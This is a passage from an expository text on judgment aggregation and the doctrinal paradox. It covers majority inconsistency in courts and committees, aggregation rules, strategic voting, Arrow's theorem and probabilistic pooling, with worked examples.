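If the members are trying to find out the truth, some distributions of judgments are more natural than others. Suppose that the contract was valid, that the defendant breached it, and that each judge has a 60 per cent chance of being right about each premise. If a judge's opinions on the two premises are independent, the judge accepts both, and therefore liability, with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In a very large court, about 60 per cent of the judges will accept that the contract was valid, about 60 per cent will accept that the defendant breached it, and only about 36 per cent will accept liability. The court will almost certainly contradict itself by accepting both premises and rejecting liability.

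Contradiction becomes unlikely in large groups when each judge is more likely than not to be right about both premises. If a judge is right about each premise with probability *p*, this requires *p*² to be greater than one half, so *p* must be greater than about 0.707. List showed that, when both premises are true, the chance of a contradiction approaches one as the group grows if *p* is between 0.5 and 0.707, and approaches zero if *p* is higher. When at least one premise is false, the chance approaches zero for any *p* above 0.5, because most members reject the false premise and most also reject liability.

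Competence makes much less difference in a court of three. If both premises are true and each judge has probability *p* of being right about each, the chance of a contradiction is 12.4 per cent when *p* is 0.6 and at most 13.2 per cent for any value of *p*.

Members need to be more accurate on each premise as the number of premises grows. For a majority to be likely to accept the conclusion when all the premises are true, each member must be right about each premise more than about 79 per cent of the time with three premises and 93 per cent with ten. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time on each of seven independent premises is right about all seven only 48 per cent of the time. If all seven are true, a large enough panel of such people will almost certainly accept every premise and reject the conclusion.

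A similar problem arises when any one of several reasons is enough to support a decision. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (2006), List imagines a legislature that unanimously wants to protect a natural habitat but rejects every proposed reason for doing so. Some members care about its beauty, others about its biodiversity, its religious significance or the tourists it attracts. Suppose there are seven reasons and each has an independent 30 per cent chance of persuading any given legislator. About 92 per cent of the legislators will then find at least one reason persuasive, but each reason will lose the vote because only about 30 per cent will accept it.

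All these figures assume that a person's opinions on different premises are independent. List stresses that the results depend heavily on this assumption. If each judge is either right about both the contract and the breach or wrong about both, then 60 per cent of a large court will accept liability as well, without contradiction. Real judges' opinions are probably partly correlated, since a judge who trusts the plaintiff's witnesses on one point is likely to trust them on the other.

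A theorem in Dietrich and List's 2026 paper seems to conflict with the competence result. If the members are independent, equally competent, and competent on every question, the chance that their median judgments are inconsistent falls to zero as the group grows. For yes-or-no questions, the median judgment is the majority judgment. The chance falls because the group's judgment on each question converges on the truth, and truths can't contradict each other.

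But the theorem requires competence on every question, including the conclusion. When the defendant is liable, judges who are right 60 per cent of the time on each of two independent premises are right about liability only 36 per cent of the time. That is worse than a coin toss, so the theorem doesn't apply. If they are right about each premise more than 70.7 per cent of the time, they are right about liability more than half the time, and the two results agree.

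Dietrich and List call the assumptions of their theorem "very unrealistic". Members often share evidence, which sometimes misleads all of them. If we assume only that members tend to be competent, larger groups are still more accurate than smaller ones. But their chance of error no longer has to fall to zero, so the argument that contradictions must disappear fails.

Condorcet's cycles of majority preference are less likely under comparable assumptions. In a jury model with three options, if each voter is even slightly more likely to choose the best option than either of the others, the chance of a cycle falls to zero as the electorate grows. List used this contrast to argue that contradictory judgments may be common even though cycles seem rare. In *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005), he described the paradox of contradictory majority judgments as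 "likely to occur under plausible conditions". That claim is reasonable for a large group whose members assess several premises separately and only moderately well, but less convincing for a panel of three or for people whose opinions on the premises tend to be correlated.

### Disagreement along a single line

Some patterns of disagreement rule out contradictions in groups of any size. List (2002) identified one, unidimensional alignment, in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*. A profile has this property if the members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. The dividing point may differ between propositions.

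The following table adapts List's example to a court of five, which votes on the legal doctrine as well as on the facts:

| | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Judge D | Judge E | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid contract? | no | no | **no** | yes | yes | **no** |
| Breach? | yes | yes | **no** | no | no | **no** |
| Liable? | yes | no | **no** | no | no | **no** |
| Is the doctrine correct? | no | yes | **yes** | yes | yes | **yes** |

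The majority agrees with Judge C, who stands in the middle, on all four questions. The judges on the winning side of any question form an unbroken block that starts at one end of the line, and a block of three or more out of five must include the middle judge. The court therefore always adopts the middle judge's judgment set, which is consistent because each judge's set is.

Members can be aligned and still disagree about most things. Judges A and E disagree on every question in the table. With an even number of members, two people are in the middle, and the group accepts whatever both of them accept. The vote is tied on exactly the questions where those two disagree, so the group has no view on them. List also proved that, on aligned profiles, majority voting is the only rule that satisfies anonymity and systematicity while producing judgments that are consistent and, except for ties, complete.

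The three judges in the original contract case can't form such a line. Anyone who is alone on a question has to stand at one of the two ends, and all three judges are alone on some question: Judge 1 in accepting liability, Judge 2 in denying the breach, and Judge 3 in denying the contract.

When the doctrine is fixed, a court of any size is aligned unless it contains all three of these kinds of judge: one who accepts both premises, one who accepts only the contract, and one who accepts only the breach. Alignment guarantees consistency, but a court that contains all three kinds can also be consistent, depending on how many judges it has of each.

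Dietrich and List describe a related condition for panels that estimate numbers. It holds when, for any two experts, one gives estimates at least as high as the other's on every variable. One expert then has the median estimate on every variable, so the panel's medians are that expert's consistent forecast. The three GDP forecasters did not meet this condition, because Expert 2 had the lowest productivity estimate and the highest employment estimate.

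Discussion could keep a group from contradicting itself without producing a consensus. In the contract case, it would only have to persuade the judges that nobody should find a breach without also finding a valid contract. They could still disagree about whether there was a contract and whether the defendant breached it, but the court could not contradict itself.

But a discussion that changes minds may also destroy alignment. Suppose that Judges 1 and 2 accept both premises and Judge 3 accepts only that the contract was valid. The majority judgments are consistent, and the court finds the defendant liable. If Judge 2 then hears a good argument and concludes that the contract was invalid, but still believes there was a breach, the court has all three kinds of judge and its majorities contradict each other.

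Two jury experiments, described in Jean-François Bonnefon's *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* (2009), provide some indirect evidence about the effects of discussion. In 1983 Hastie and colleagues compared juries that first tried to agree on the facts with juries that mainly discussed which verdict they preferred. The juries that began with the facts worked more thoroughly and were more satisfied with their deliberation. In 1991 Kameda used the timing of the group's decision to encourage one style of discussion or the other. Participants on the losing side changed their opinions more, and agreed more with the final judgment, after discussing the issues one by one.

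These findings make it plausible that the style of discussion affects how judgments line up, but they don't establish it. Greater agreement with a verdict could come from alignment, ordinary consensus, or a feeling that the procedure was fair. A direct test would record every member's judgment on every proposition before and after the discussion, and check how close the members were to forming a line each time.

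### How people resolve the paradox

Bonnefon also studied what people think a group should do when its majorities conflict. The first study, *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions* (2007), gave 1,092 people a story about a company whose seven administrators must decide whether an employee fits the profile for a new position, which requires being both young and trilingual. Four administrators think the employee is young and four think the employee is trilingual, but only two think the employee is both. The employee would get the position if the administrators voted on each criterion separately, but not if they voted on the whole profile.

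Different participants read different versions of the story. The position was either one that everybody wanted or one that nobody wanted. In some versions Bonnefon also replaced "trilingual" with strong experience in managing teams, which young people are less likely to have. The share of participants who preferred to vote on each criterion varied as follows:

| | Criteria that go together | Criteria that rarely go together |
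|---|---|---|
| Unwanted position | 35% | 42% |
| Coveted position | 50% | 52% |

People were more willing to vote on each criterion when this would benefit the employee. The difficulty of finding someone who met both criteria had a smaller effect. Perceived simplicity mattered far more than either. Participants generally found a single vote on the whole profile simpler, and those who did tended to prefer it.

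The 2009 article reports two further experiments, in which each participant saw the same pattern of votes twice. In the first, 260 people learned that four of seven experts considered an employee competent and four considered the employee motivated, but only two thought the employee was both. Asked whether the employee was "competent and motivated", 61 per cent said yes, the answer that follows from the majority vote on each quality. When they later saw the same table with the words changed to "incompetent" and "unmotivated", only 45 per cent gave the answer that follows from the majority vote on each quality.

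The second experiment, with 244 other people, replaced "and" with "or". Only three of the seven experts thought the employee competent and only three thought the employee motivated, but five accepted at least one of the two descriptions. When the wording was positive, 57 per cent of participants followed the majority on the combined description, compared with 44 per cent when it was negative.

In both experiments and with both wordings, most participants chose the answer that was kinder to the employee, even when this meant switching procedures. Bonnefon suggests that people pick whichever procedure is more likely to prevent the mistake that worries them most. But the positive wording always came first, so the experiments can't rule out an effect of the order.

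People may also care about how a decision treats those who lose the vote. Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2016) studied this using conflicting arguments in *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*. In their example, a witness claims to have seen a suspect, Stephen, near a crime scene. Six of ten jurors think it was too dark for the witness to be reliable, and four think the place was well lit. Under a plurality principle, the jury follows the six and finds no evidence against Stephen. Under a more cautious principle, the jury never contradicts any member's judgment, so it remains undecided.

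Awad and colleagues varied the size of the minority, whether the decision would harm someone, and whether the members would have to defend it or share the blame for a mistake. Participants mostly favoured the plurality principle, though not under all conditions. Unlike the cautious rules they compared it with, a rule that applies this principle argument by argument can give inconsistent results. But the jury's plurality judgments about Stephen are consistent, so preferring plurality in such a case doesn't show that people would accept a contradiction to get it.

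Participants in all these experiments assessed other people's votes on paper. They had no opinions of their own to defend about the employee or the suspect, and they didn't have to act on the outcome with colleagues who disagreed. The studies measure which procedure or result appeals to an onlooker, but not how often real committees produce contradictory majorities or what their members do when they notice the contradiction.

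It is also unclear how well people understand the choice of procedure. In his review of this research, *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists*, Bonnefon (2011) recalls that many participants in his pilot studies could not correctly apply a premise-based rule when asked to. He worries that this leaves groups open to manipulation, because whoever chooses the procedure can choose the outcome. For example, a chair who already knows how the members judge each question could propose the procedure that gives the result the chair wants.

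## How groups restore consistency, and what each method costs

A group whose majority judgments contradict each other must give up some condition, and List and Pettit sort its options by which condition that is. They quickly reject two. The three-judge court could keep its contradictory judgments, or accept that there was a contract and a breach but refuse to draw any conclusion. Nobody could act on either result. If the members' opinions happen to fall along a single line, majority voting produces consistent judgments and the group gives up only universal domain, but a group that can't count on this needs a different rule.

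Several rules keep the court from contradicting itself, but they lead to different verdicts. In the earlier example, Judge 1 accepts the contract, the breach and liability; Judge 2 accepts only the contract; and Judge 3 accepts only the breach.

### Premises or verdict

Under the premise-based rule, the defendant is liable, since both premises pass by two votes to one. The rule gives up independence, because the court's judgment on liability depends on what the judges think about the other two questions.

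The method works for many other agendas. Franz Dietrich's *Judgment aggregation: (im)possibility theorems* (2006) showed that it always gives consistent results if the premises are logically independent, meaning that every combination of yes and no answers to them is possible. But someone has to choose the premises, and List and Pettit point out that members may disagree about which propositions to treat as premises. One member may judge a compound claim by its parts, while another is surer about the compound claim and adjusts their view of the parts to fit.

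Bovens and Rabinowicz show in *Democracy and Argument* that the verdict can also depend on how finely the group divides its premises. Their example is abstract, but a court could face the same problem. Suppose a contract is valid if the parties either signed it or agreed to it before witnesses, and the defendant breached it if the goods were either late or faulty. One judge believes that the parties signed and the goods were late. Another believes that they agreed before witnesses and the goods were faulty. The third believes none of this. Two of the three judges then think there was a valid contract and a breach, so a vote on those two premises makes the defendant liable. But each of the four detailed claims has only one supporter, so a vote on those claims clears the defendant.

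A premise-based group can even reach a decision that every member opposes, as the employees did over their safety guard. Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, asked whether a group can prevent this by changing how it votes on the premises. If a decision requires three premises to hold, the group can prevent it by requiring more than two thirds of the votes for each premise. Fewer than a third of the members then reject each accepted premise, so at least one member accepts all three and supports the decision.

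Changing the voting thresholds can't solve this problem for other kinds of decision. Suppose a journal publishes papers that meet at least three of four criteria. One referee thinks a paper meets only the first and second, another only the second and third, and another only the first and third. All three would reject the paper, but majorities find that it meets the first three criteria, so the journal accepts it. Nehring proves that if a decision depends on four or more premises and requires more than one of them but not all, every rule that settles the premises separately, whatever its voting thresholds, will sometimes overturn a unanimous opinion, unless the rule is a dictatorship.

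Nehring thinks that this is a serious fault when the members have a shared interest in the outcome, but not when they share responsibility for a decision. On this view, it would be hard to justify making the employees pay for a guard that none of them wants. Judges differ because they are applying the law to someone else. They may also care about the precedent that a finding on one premise would set, so even if they all agree on the verdict, they may not all want the court to reach it.

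Under the conclusion-based rule, the court clears the defendant but takes no position on the premises, so its judgments are incomplete. In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List connect this rule with the liberal idea that a group should decide only what to do and leave its members' reasons private. Pettit prefers the premise-based rule because people can contest a public decision more easily when they can question the reasons for it.

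### A deciding judge or a larger majority

The court could instead let one judge decide everything, which gives up anonymity. The defendant is liable if Judge 1 decides, but not if Judge 2 or Judge 3 does. List and Pettit describe a milder version in which one member steps in only when the majority judgments conflict, and the other members can appeal. They think company directors have roughly this role.

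A group can also require a larger majority. A group that votes on *k* questions never contradicts itself if it accepts only propositions that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members support. The court votes on three questions, so a proposition needs more than two thirds of the votes, which means all three judges. They are not unanimous on any question, so the court avoids contradiction but gives up completeness, with no view on the contract, the breach or liability.

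This threshold works for the same reason as Nehring's. For any three propositions the court accepts, at least one judge accepts all three, and that judge is consistent. List reports a later improvement in which *k* is the size of the largest minimally inconsistent set on the agenda, so the court could add ten unrelated questions and still need only just over two thirds of the votes.

Larger courts can reach some judgments under this rule, but may be unable to draw conclusions from them. In a court of nine, a judgment needs seven votes. Suppose that seven judges accept that there was a valid contract and seven accept that the defendant breached it, but only five accept both. The court then accepts both claims but has no view on whether the defendant is liable. It could add liability to its judgments because liability follows in law from the other two, and the result would still be consistent,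 but the court would no longer be deciding liability by the votes on liability.

List describes theorems about groups that want to accept whatever follows from their judgments and to decide each question only by the votes on that question. On many agendas, the only rules that do both are oligarchies, in which the group accepts exactly what a fixed set of members all accept. To treat members equally, the group has to include everyone in that set, which lets any member block any judgment. List suggests that bodies with a strong habit of consensus, such as the UN Security Council, might accept the risk of deadlock. List and Pettit think most groups would get nothing done under such a rule.

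### When earlier decisions bind later ones

Under a sequential priority rule, the group decides questions in a fixed order, following the majority on each one unless its earlier decisions already settle the answer. The premise-based rule is a special case, and both rules violate independence.

The three-judge court always decides the last question against the majority view. If liability comes last, the court has already accepted the contract and the breach, so it must find the defendant liable. If the breach comes last, it has already accepted the contract and rejected liability, so it must deny the breach. If the contract comes last, it has already accepted the breach and rejected liability, so it must deny the contract. The order alone determines whether the court ends up with the opinions of Judge 1, Judge 2 or Judge 3.

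The same thing can happen to List and Pettit's party, which votes for tax cuts in January and for more defence spending in June, and must decide in September whether to reduce spending elsewhere. To complete the story, suppose that the party has ruled out borrowing, so the tax cuts and the defence spending together require reductions elsewhere. Suppose also that it has three equally large wings. One wants the tax cuts and the defence spending, and accepts the reductions. Another wants only the tax cuts, and the remaining wing wants only the defence spending. Two thirds of the party therefore favour the tax cuts, two thirds favour the defence spending, and two thirds oppose the reductions. The programme depends on the order of the votes (bold marks a decision that goes against the majority):

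| Order of the votes | Tax cuts | More defence spending | Reductions elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes, defence, reductions | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Taxes, reductions, defence | yes | **no** | no |
| Defence, reductions, taxes | **no** | yes | no |

No party member changes their mind between rows. In September the party could also reverse one of its earlier decisions, but it can't use the members' votes to choose which one, because two thirds of members support each.

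A group's judgments are path-dependent when they vary with the order in which it considers the questions. *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (List 2002) traced this to failures of rationality. A person with consistent and complete judgments can answer a list of questions in any order and give the same answers, because no answer rules out a later one. A group that follows its majorities can do this only if the majority judgments are consistent.

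Path dependence is sometimes desirable. For example, a country may want its constitution to bind its later laws. But path dependence also gives power to whoever sets the order in which issues are decided. A party leader who wants tax cuts and is indifferent to defence can get them by making sure that the vote on taxes doesn't come last.

Choosing the wording of the questions can be as powerful as choosing their order. Dietrich describes a cabinet with three equal camps. The first thinks the country can afford a budget deficit and should spend more on education, the second thinks it can afford a deficit but shouldn't spend more, and the third rejects both claims. If the cabinet votes on these two claims, it rejects the extra spending. But if the chair replaces the second claim with "we should spend more on education if and only if we can afford a deficit", the first and third camps accept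 the new claim. A majority still accepts that the country can afford a deficit, and together these two results commit the cabinet to the extra spending.

The two original claims are logically unconnected, so the cabinet could never have contradicted itself by voting on them. Dietrich proves that even on such a simple agenda, every rule that always gives consistent and complete judgments is vulnerable to some rewording of this kind, unless it is a dictatorship or gives the same answer whatever the members think.

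### The nearest consistent judgments

Distance-based rules don't rank the questions at all. The group looks for the consistent and complete judgment set that disagrees with its members as little as possible. One way to measure this is to count the questions on which the group and each member give different answers, and add up the results. For the three judges, the four possible judgment sets score as follows:

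| The court accepts | Differences from Judge 1 | From Judge 2 | From Judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, breach and liability | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Contract only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Breach only | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| None of them | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The rule excludes only the last set. The other three sets are the judges' own opinions, and they tie, so the court still needs a way to choose among them.

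The tie arises because all three majorities are equally narrow. The majority judgments themselves would score 3, since each judge disagrees with them on one question, but they are inconsistent. To be consistent, the court has to overrule at least one majority, and each one it overrules adds that vote's margin to the total. Every margin here is one vote, so overruling any one majority gives a total of 4. Denying both the contract and the breach overrules two majorities and gives 5.

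In a larger court the margins usually differ, and the rule can settle the case. Suppose that three of seven judges accept all three claims, two accept only the contract and two accept only the breach. The contract and the breach each pass by five votes to two, while liability fails by four to three. Overruling the majority on liability adds one to the total, and overruling it on the contract or the breach adds three, so the court finds the defendant liable.

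Unlike the premise-based rule, this method treats all propositions equally. But it also gives up independence, because the court's judgment on the breach depends on how close the votes on the contract and on liability were.

### Voting against one's own opinion

All these results assume the members report their opinions honestly. Suppose the court uses the premise-based rule and Judge 3 cares only about sparing the defendant. If everyone votes honestly, the defendant has to pay. But Judge 3 can vote that there was no breach, despite believing there was one. The court then finds no breach, by two votes to one, and the defendant wins. Judge 2 could get the same result by voting that there was no contract. Under the conclusion-based rule, neither judge has any reason to lie, because voting honestly against liability is already the most either can do to help the defendant.

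Dietrich and List (2007) worked out what happens if every member cares only about the verdict. A judge who opposes liability can do no better than vote against both premises, and one who favours liability can do no better than vote for both. The votes on each premise then match the judges' opinions on liability, so the premise-based rule gives the same verdict as the conclusion-based rule. In the three-judge court, the judges reject both premises by two votes to one. The court clears the defendant and records that there was no contract and no breach, although two judges believe there was a contract and two believe there was a breach.

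Judges who care only about the court's findings on the premises have no reason to misreport their views under the premise-based rule. Dietrich and List note that supporters of deliberative democracy tend to expect this attitude, while economists usually assume that people care about outcomes. Dietrich and List regard people's actual motives as an empirical question whose answer depends on the setting.

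A rule is manipulable if a member who disagrees with the group on some proposition can sometimes change the group's judgment on it by misreporting their own judgments. This definition concerns only the opportunity to manipulate, whatever the members want. Dietrich and List showed that, among rules that accept every profile of individual judgments, the non-manipulable ones are exactly those that satisfy independence and monotonicity.

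Independence is necessary because a rule that violates it can be manipulated. Under such a rule, there are two profiles in which each judge's opinion on, say, the breach is the same, but the court's judgment on the breach differs. If we change the first profile into the second one judge at a time, the court's judgment on the breach must flip at some step, when a single judge changes opinions only on other questions. The court therefore disagrees with that judge about the breach either before or after the step. If the judge's true opinions are the ones that lead to the disagreement, the judge can get the court to agree by reporting the other set.

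Monotonicity is necessary for a similar reason. If extra support for a proposition could turn the group against it, a supporter would sometimes do better by pretending to oppose it.

Dietrich and List extended this reasoning to numerical estimates in 2026. A non-manipulable rule must satisfy independence and reinforcement monotonicity. Their impossibility theorem therefore implies that, for a non-simple problem, no non-manipulable rule can simultaneously accept every combination of members' estimates, always give consistent results, treat members equally and satisfy pairwise neutrality.

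Taking the median for each variable is non-manipulable, but it gave the three GDP forecasters inconsistent figures. They can restore consistency by taking medians only for productivity and employment and multiplying them, which gives a GDP of 2,756 billion euros. But Expert 2 believes GDP will be 3,393 billion and would like a higher estimate. Expert 2 can report a productivity of 120 thousand euros per worker instead of 87 thousand, which raises the median productivity from 106 to 116 thousand and the panel's GDP estimate to 3,016 billion.

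For the original court, the one exception is the veto rule, which requires every judge's vote for any positive finding. This rule is consistent and non-manipulable. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it violates pairwise neutrality. If some judges accept everything and the rest reject everything, those who reject win, however few they are.

A member with an opportunity to manipulate will use it only if they know roughly how the others will vote and care more about the result than about being honest. The theorems don't show how often both are true.

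### Which rule finds the truth

If there is a fact about whether the defendant is liable, the court can also choose a rule by how often it gets the answer right. Bovens and Rabinowicz compared the premise-based and conclusion-based rules under assumptions like those of Condorcet's jury theorem. They assumed that members vote honestly and that each has the same chance *p*, above one half, of being right about each premise. They also assumed that each premise is true with probability *q*, and that all of these are independent.

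The premise-based rule is always better at reaching the right verdict for the right reasons. If most members are right about both premises, most are right about each, so the premise-based rule succeeds whenever the conclusion-based rule does. It can also succeed when different majorities are right about different premises. If three judges are each right about each premise 60 per cent of the time, the premise-based rule gets both premises right 42 per cent of the time, while a majority of the judges get both right only 30 per cent of the time.

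If only the verdict matters, the conclusion-based rule is sometimes better. A judge who wrongly believes that there was no contract and wrongly believes that there was a breach still correctly concludes that the defendant isn't liable. The conclusion-based rule benefits more from such lucky mistakes. Bovens and Rabinowicz found that it tends to do better when the group is small, its members are not very competent and the conclusion is rarely true. The table gives the chance of a correct verdict when *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.5, calculated from their formulas:

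| | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| 3 members | 71% | 73% |
| 101 members | 98% | 75% |

The conclusion-based rule's advantage in the small court comes mainly from rarely finding anyone liable. Both premises are true only a quarter of the time, so a court that always cleared the defendant would be right 75 per cent of the time. With 101 members, the rule almost never finds the defendant liable, even when the defendant is. If the members are right about each premise more than about 71 per cent of the time, both rules are almost always right in large groups, and the choice between them matters less.

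The premise-based rule's advantage in the larger group depends on members voting honestly. Bovens and Rabinowicz left open how much strategic voting would change their comparison. If all 101 members cared only about the verdict and voted accordingly, the two rules would give the same verdicts, as Dietrich and List showed, and the premise-based rule's 98 per cent would fall to 75.

### Consistency without responsiveness

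The three-judge court's majority judgments contradict each other, so any complete and consistent set of judgments it adopts must go against a majority of its judges on at least one question. List and Pettit conclude that, strictly speaking, groups don't escape the impossibility theorem. They become consistent by responding less closely to their members. To reach a consistent view on every question, without a dictator or a veto for every judge, the court can't decide each question only by the votes on that question, so counting the judges who believe there was a breach isn't enough to tell whether the court believes it.

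## From consistent judgments to a single goal

A court that uses the premise-based rule never contradicts itself, but consistent judgments don't amount to a single goal. A group with a single goal also ranks the outcomes it could bring about and keeps the same ranking from one choice to the next.

People call a group incoherent for at least three reasons. Its judgments may contradict each other, as when the court finds a contract and a breach but no liability. Its preferences may be cyclic, so that it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Or it may have several goals and no fixed way of ranking them. A university may want good research and good teaching without a settled view on how much of one to give up for the other. It isn't pursuing a single goal, even though it hasn't contradicted itself and its preferences needn't form a cycle.

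### Preferences that run in a circle

Majority voting can produce cyclic preferences in the same way that it can produce contradictory judgments. Suppose a town council of three can build a library, a pool or a clinic on its one plot of land. Member 1 ranks the library first, the pool second and the clinic third. Member 2's order is pool, clinic, library, and Member 3's is clinic, library, pool.

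| | Library better than pool? | Pool better than clinic? | Library better than clinic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Member 2 | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | yes | no | no |
| **Majority** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

This is Condorcet's cycle. In 2004 List and Pettit showed that it is also a case of inconsistent majority judgments on propositions of the form "x is better than y". Transitivity connects these propositions, as contract law connected the ones in the court example. It requires anyone who ranks the library above the pool and the pool above the clinic to rank the library above the clinic.

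The translation treats preferences as beliefs about what is better, and some people will object that a preference is closer to a desire. Dietrich and List reply that we can also read each proposition as "the group prefers x to y" and treat the members as wanting it to be true rather than believing it, which leaves the mathematics unchanged.

A council with cyclic preferences can lose money without getting anything for it. Suppose it has plans for a library, and an architect charges a small fee for each change. Members 2 and 3 vote to switch to the clinic, Members 1 and 2 then vote to switch to the pool, and Members 1 and 3 vote to go back to the library, so the council has paid three fees and has the same plans it started with.

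### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that other voting rules have the same problem. Suppose a group ranks three or more options by a rule that must give a transitive ranking whatever rankings the members hold. The rule must also rank x above y if every member does, and its ranking of x and y must depend only on how the members rank those two. Arrow showed that only a dictatorship meets these conditions.

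Dietrich and List derived Arrow's theorem, for rankings without ties, from their theorem about agendas that are totally blocked and even-number-negatable. Arrow's requirement about pairs of options becomes independence, and his requirement about unanimous preferences becomes unanimity preservation. Three options are enough to give the agenda both properties. For example, "library better than pool" conditionally entails "library better than clinic", given that the pool is better than the clinic. That claim conditionally entails "pool better than clinic", given that the pool is better than the library, which in turn conditionally entails "pool better than library", given that the clinic is better than the library. This chain leads from a claim to its opposite, and similar chains connect all the other claims.

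The veto rule could work on the court's agenda because no chain led from a negative finding back to a positive one. Rankings do not separate negative from positive judgments in this way, because denying that the library is better than the pool means asserting that the pool is better. Suppose the council consists only of Members 2 and 3, and its default ranking puts the library first, the pool second and the clinic third. It reverses the order of a pair only if both members disagree with that order, and the only such pair is the library and the clinic. The council therefore puts the clinic above the library, but keeps the library above the pool and the pool above the clinic, which is a cycle.

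List and Pettit had earlier proved a simpler theorem about rankings. It requires anonymity and the same criterion for every pair of options, neither of which Arrow's theorem requires, but it drops Arrow's condition that the group respect unanimous preferences. Porello (2010) showed in *Ranking judgments in Arrow's setting* that this theorem also follows from Arrow's.

Translating judgments into preferences is harder. The options would have to be whole judgment sets, but a judge who submits one reveals only a favourite, not a ranking of the rest. List and Pettit show that the missing rankings matter. Suppose Judges 1 and 2 rank Judge 3's opinion, that there was a breach but no contract, as the second-best judgment set. It then beats every other set in a majority vote, because Judge 3 and at least one other judge always prefer it. The court has a winner among judgment sets even though its majorities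 on the three separate questions contradict each other.

Contradictory judgments and cyclic preferences still have a common source, which List and Pettit explain by adapting an observation by the mathematician Donald Saari. A rule that satisfies anonymity and independence uses only the number of people who accept each proposition. In the court, two judges accept the contract, two accept the breach and one accepts liability. Three inconsistent judges could produce the same totals if two of them accepted the contract and the breach but denied liability, and the third denied both premises but accepted liability. The rule has to give both courts the same result, so it ignores the fact that the judges in the first court are consistent, which makes it unsurprising that the result can be inconsistent.

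A rule that uses more information can avoid cycles. The Borda count, for example, gives each option points for its place in each member's ranking. But if the council awards two points for first place and one for second, all three projects score three points and the council still has to break the tie.

### Averaging degrees of belief

Groups that work with probabilities have a better way out. Linear pooling means forming a group's probabilities as a weighted average of its members' probabilities. Suppose the three judges are certain of their opinions, so that each gives every proposition a probability of 1 or 0, and the court weights them equally:

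| | Valid contract | Breach | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Judge 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2/3** | **2/3** | **1/3** |
| **Above one half?** | **yes** | **yes** | **no** |

The averages are coherent because they are the probabilities of someone who thinks each judge has a one-third chance of being right about the whole case. Linear pooling gives coherent probabilities for any group because the laws that connect the probabilities of different propositions involve only sums, which averaging preserves. For instance, the probability that there was a valid contract is the probability that there was a valid contract and a breach plus the probability that there was a valid contract and no breach.

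List points out that linear pooling meets the probabilistic counterparts of all the conditions that no yes-or-no rule can meet together. It accepts any combination of coherent opinions, gives a coherent result, respects unanimity, treats all propositions alike and, if the weights are equal, treats all members alike. In 1981 Kevin McConway proved that a group has to use linear pooling if it judges every combination of at least three basic possibilities, respects unanimity, and bases its probability for each proposition only on the members' probabilities for that proposition. Because linear pooling meets these conditions, there is reason for caution in applying the impossibility theorems to anything that adds up graded signals, as a neural network does.

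But the contradiction returns when the court has to answer yes or no. If it accepts every proposition with a probability above one half, it accepts that there was a contract and a breach but rejects liability. When all the members are certain, this rule is equivalent to majority voting, because a proposition's average probability is above one half exactly when a majority accepts it. Accepting only propositions with a probability above two thirds would leave the court with no answers, just as requiring a larger majority did.

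Some decisions can be made without answering yes or no to each question. An insurer deciding how much to offer in a settlement can multiply the damages by the one-third chance of liability without deciding whether there was a contract, but a court that has to publish findings can't do this.

A single person can face the same difficulty. A judge who thinks the three accounts of the case equally likely has the same probabilities as the court, and reaches the same contradiction by believing whatever is more likely than not. *From degrees of belief to binary beliefs* (Dietrich and List, 2018) proves that, outside limiting cases, no rule for turning degrees of belief into yes-or-no beliefs meets four initially plausible conditions. The result follows directly from the judgment-aggregation version of Arrow's theorem.

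### Voters as lottery tickets

The single judge's difficulty resembles the lottery paradox, a well-known puzzle about belief that Henry Kyburg described in 1961. Suppose a fair lottery has a thousand tickets, exactly one of which will win. Each ticket has a 99.9 per cent chance of losing, which seems a good enough reason to believe that it will lose. But someone who believes this of every ticket, and accepts what follows from their beliefs, must conclude that no ticket will win.

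Douven and Romeijn, in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox*, treat voters as equally probable possibilities. If each of the thousand members of a parliament is certain that a different lottery ticket will win, then for every ticket, 999 members vote that it will lose, although they all agree that one will win. The share of members who accept a proposition obeys the laws of probability, so results about the lottery paradox carry over to voting.

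Douven and Romeijn used this to prove an impossibility theorem that doesn't assume independence. The theorem covers rules that combine all the votes on all the propositions in any way, as long as they use only formal features, such as numbers and logical relations, and ignore what the propositions are about. Suppose the group must be consistent, and must accept "*p* and *q*" whenever it accepts *p* and accepts *q*. Then, if no two members have identical opinions and the agenda contains every logical combination of the questions, the group can accept only what all its members accept.

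The three judges illustrate the proof. Suppose the court accepts the contract, which Judges 1 and 2 support. If Judge 3 trades places with Judge 1, the supporters become Judges 2 and 3, the two who reject liability. If Judge 3 trades places with Judge 2 instead, they become Judges 1 and 3, the two who accept the breach. The three propositions have the same formal position, so a court that accepts one must accept them all, and it contradicts itself by accepting the contract and the breach while rejecting liability.

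The premise-based rule avoids the theorem because someone has chosen the contract and the breach as premises based on what they mean. The distance-based rule uses only formal information, and it produced a tie for the three judges.

Douven and Romeijn's theorem applies only to groups whose members' opinions divide in this way, or to groups made up of equally large parties whose opinions do. They think such divisions are common enough to matter, and it would be odd for a parliament to vote normally on most days but require unanimity whenever its members all disagreed.

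### Beliefs and values together

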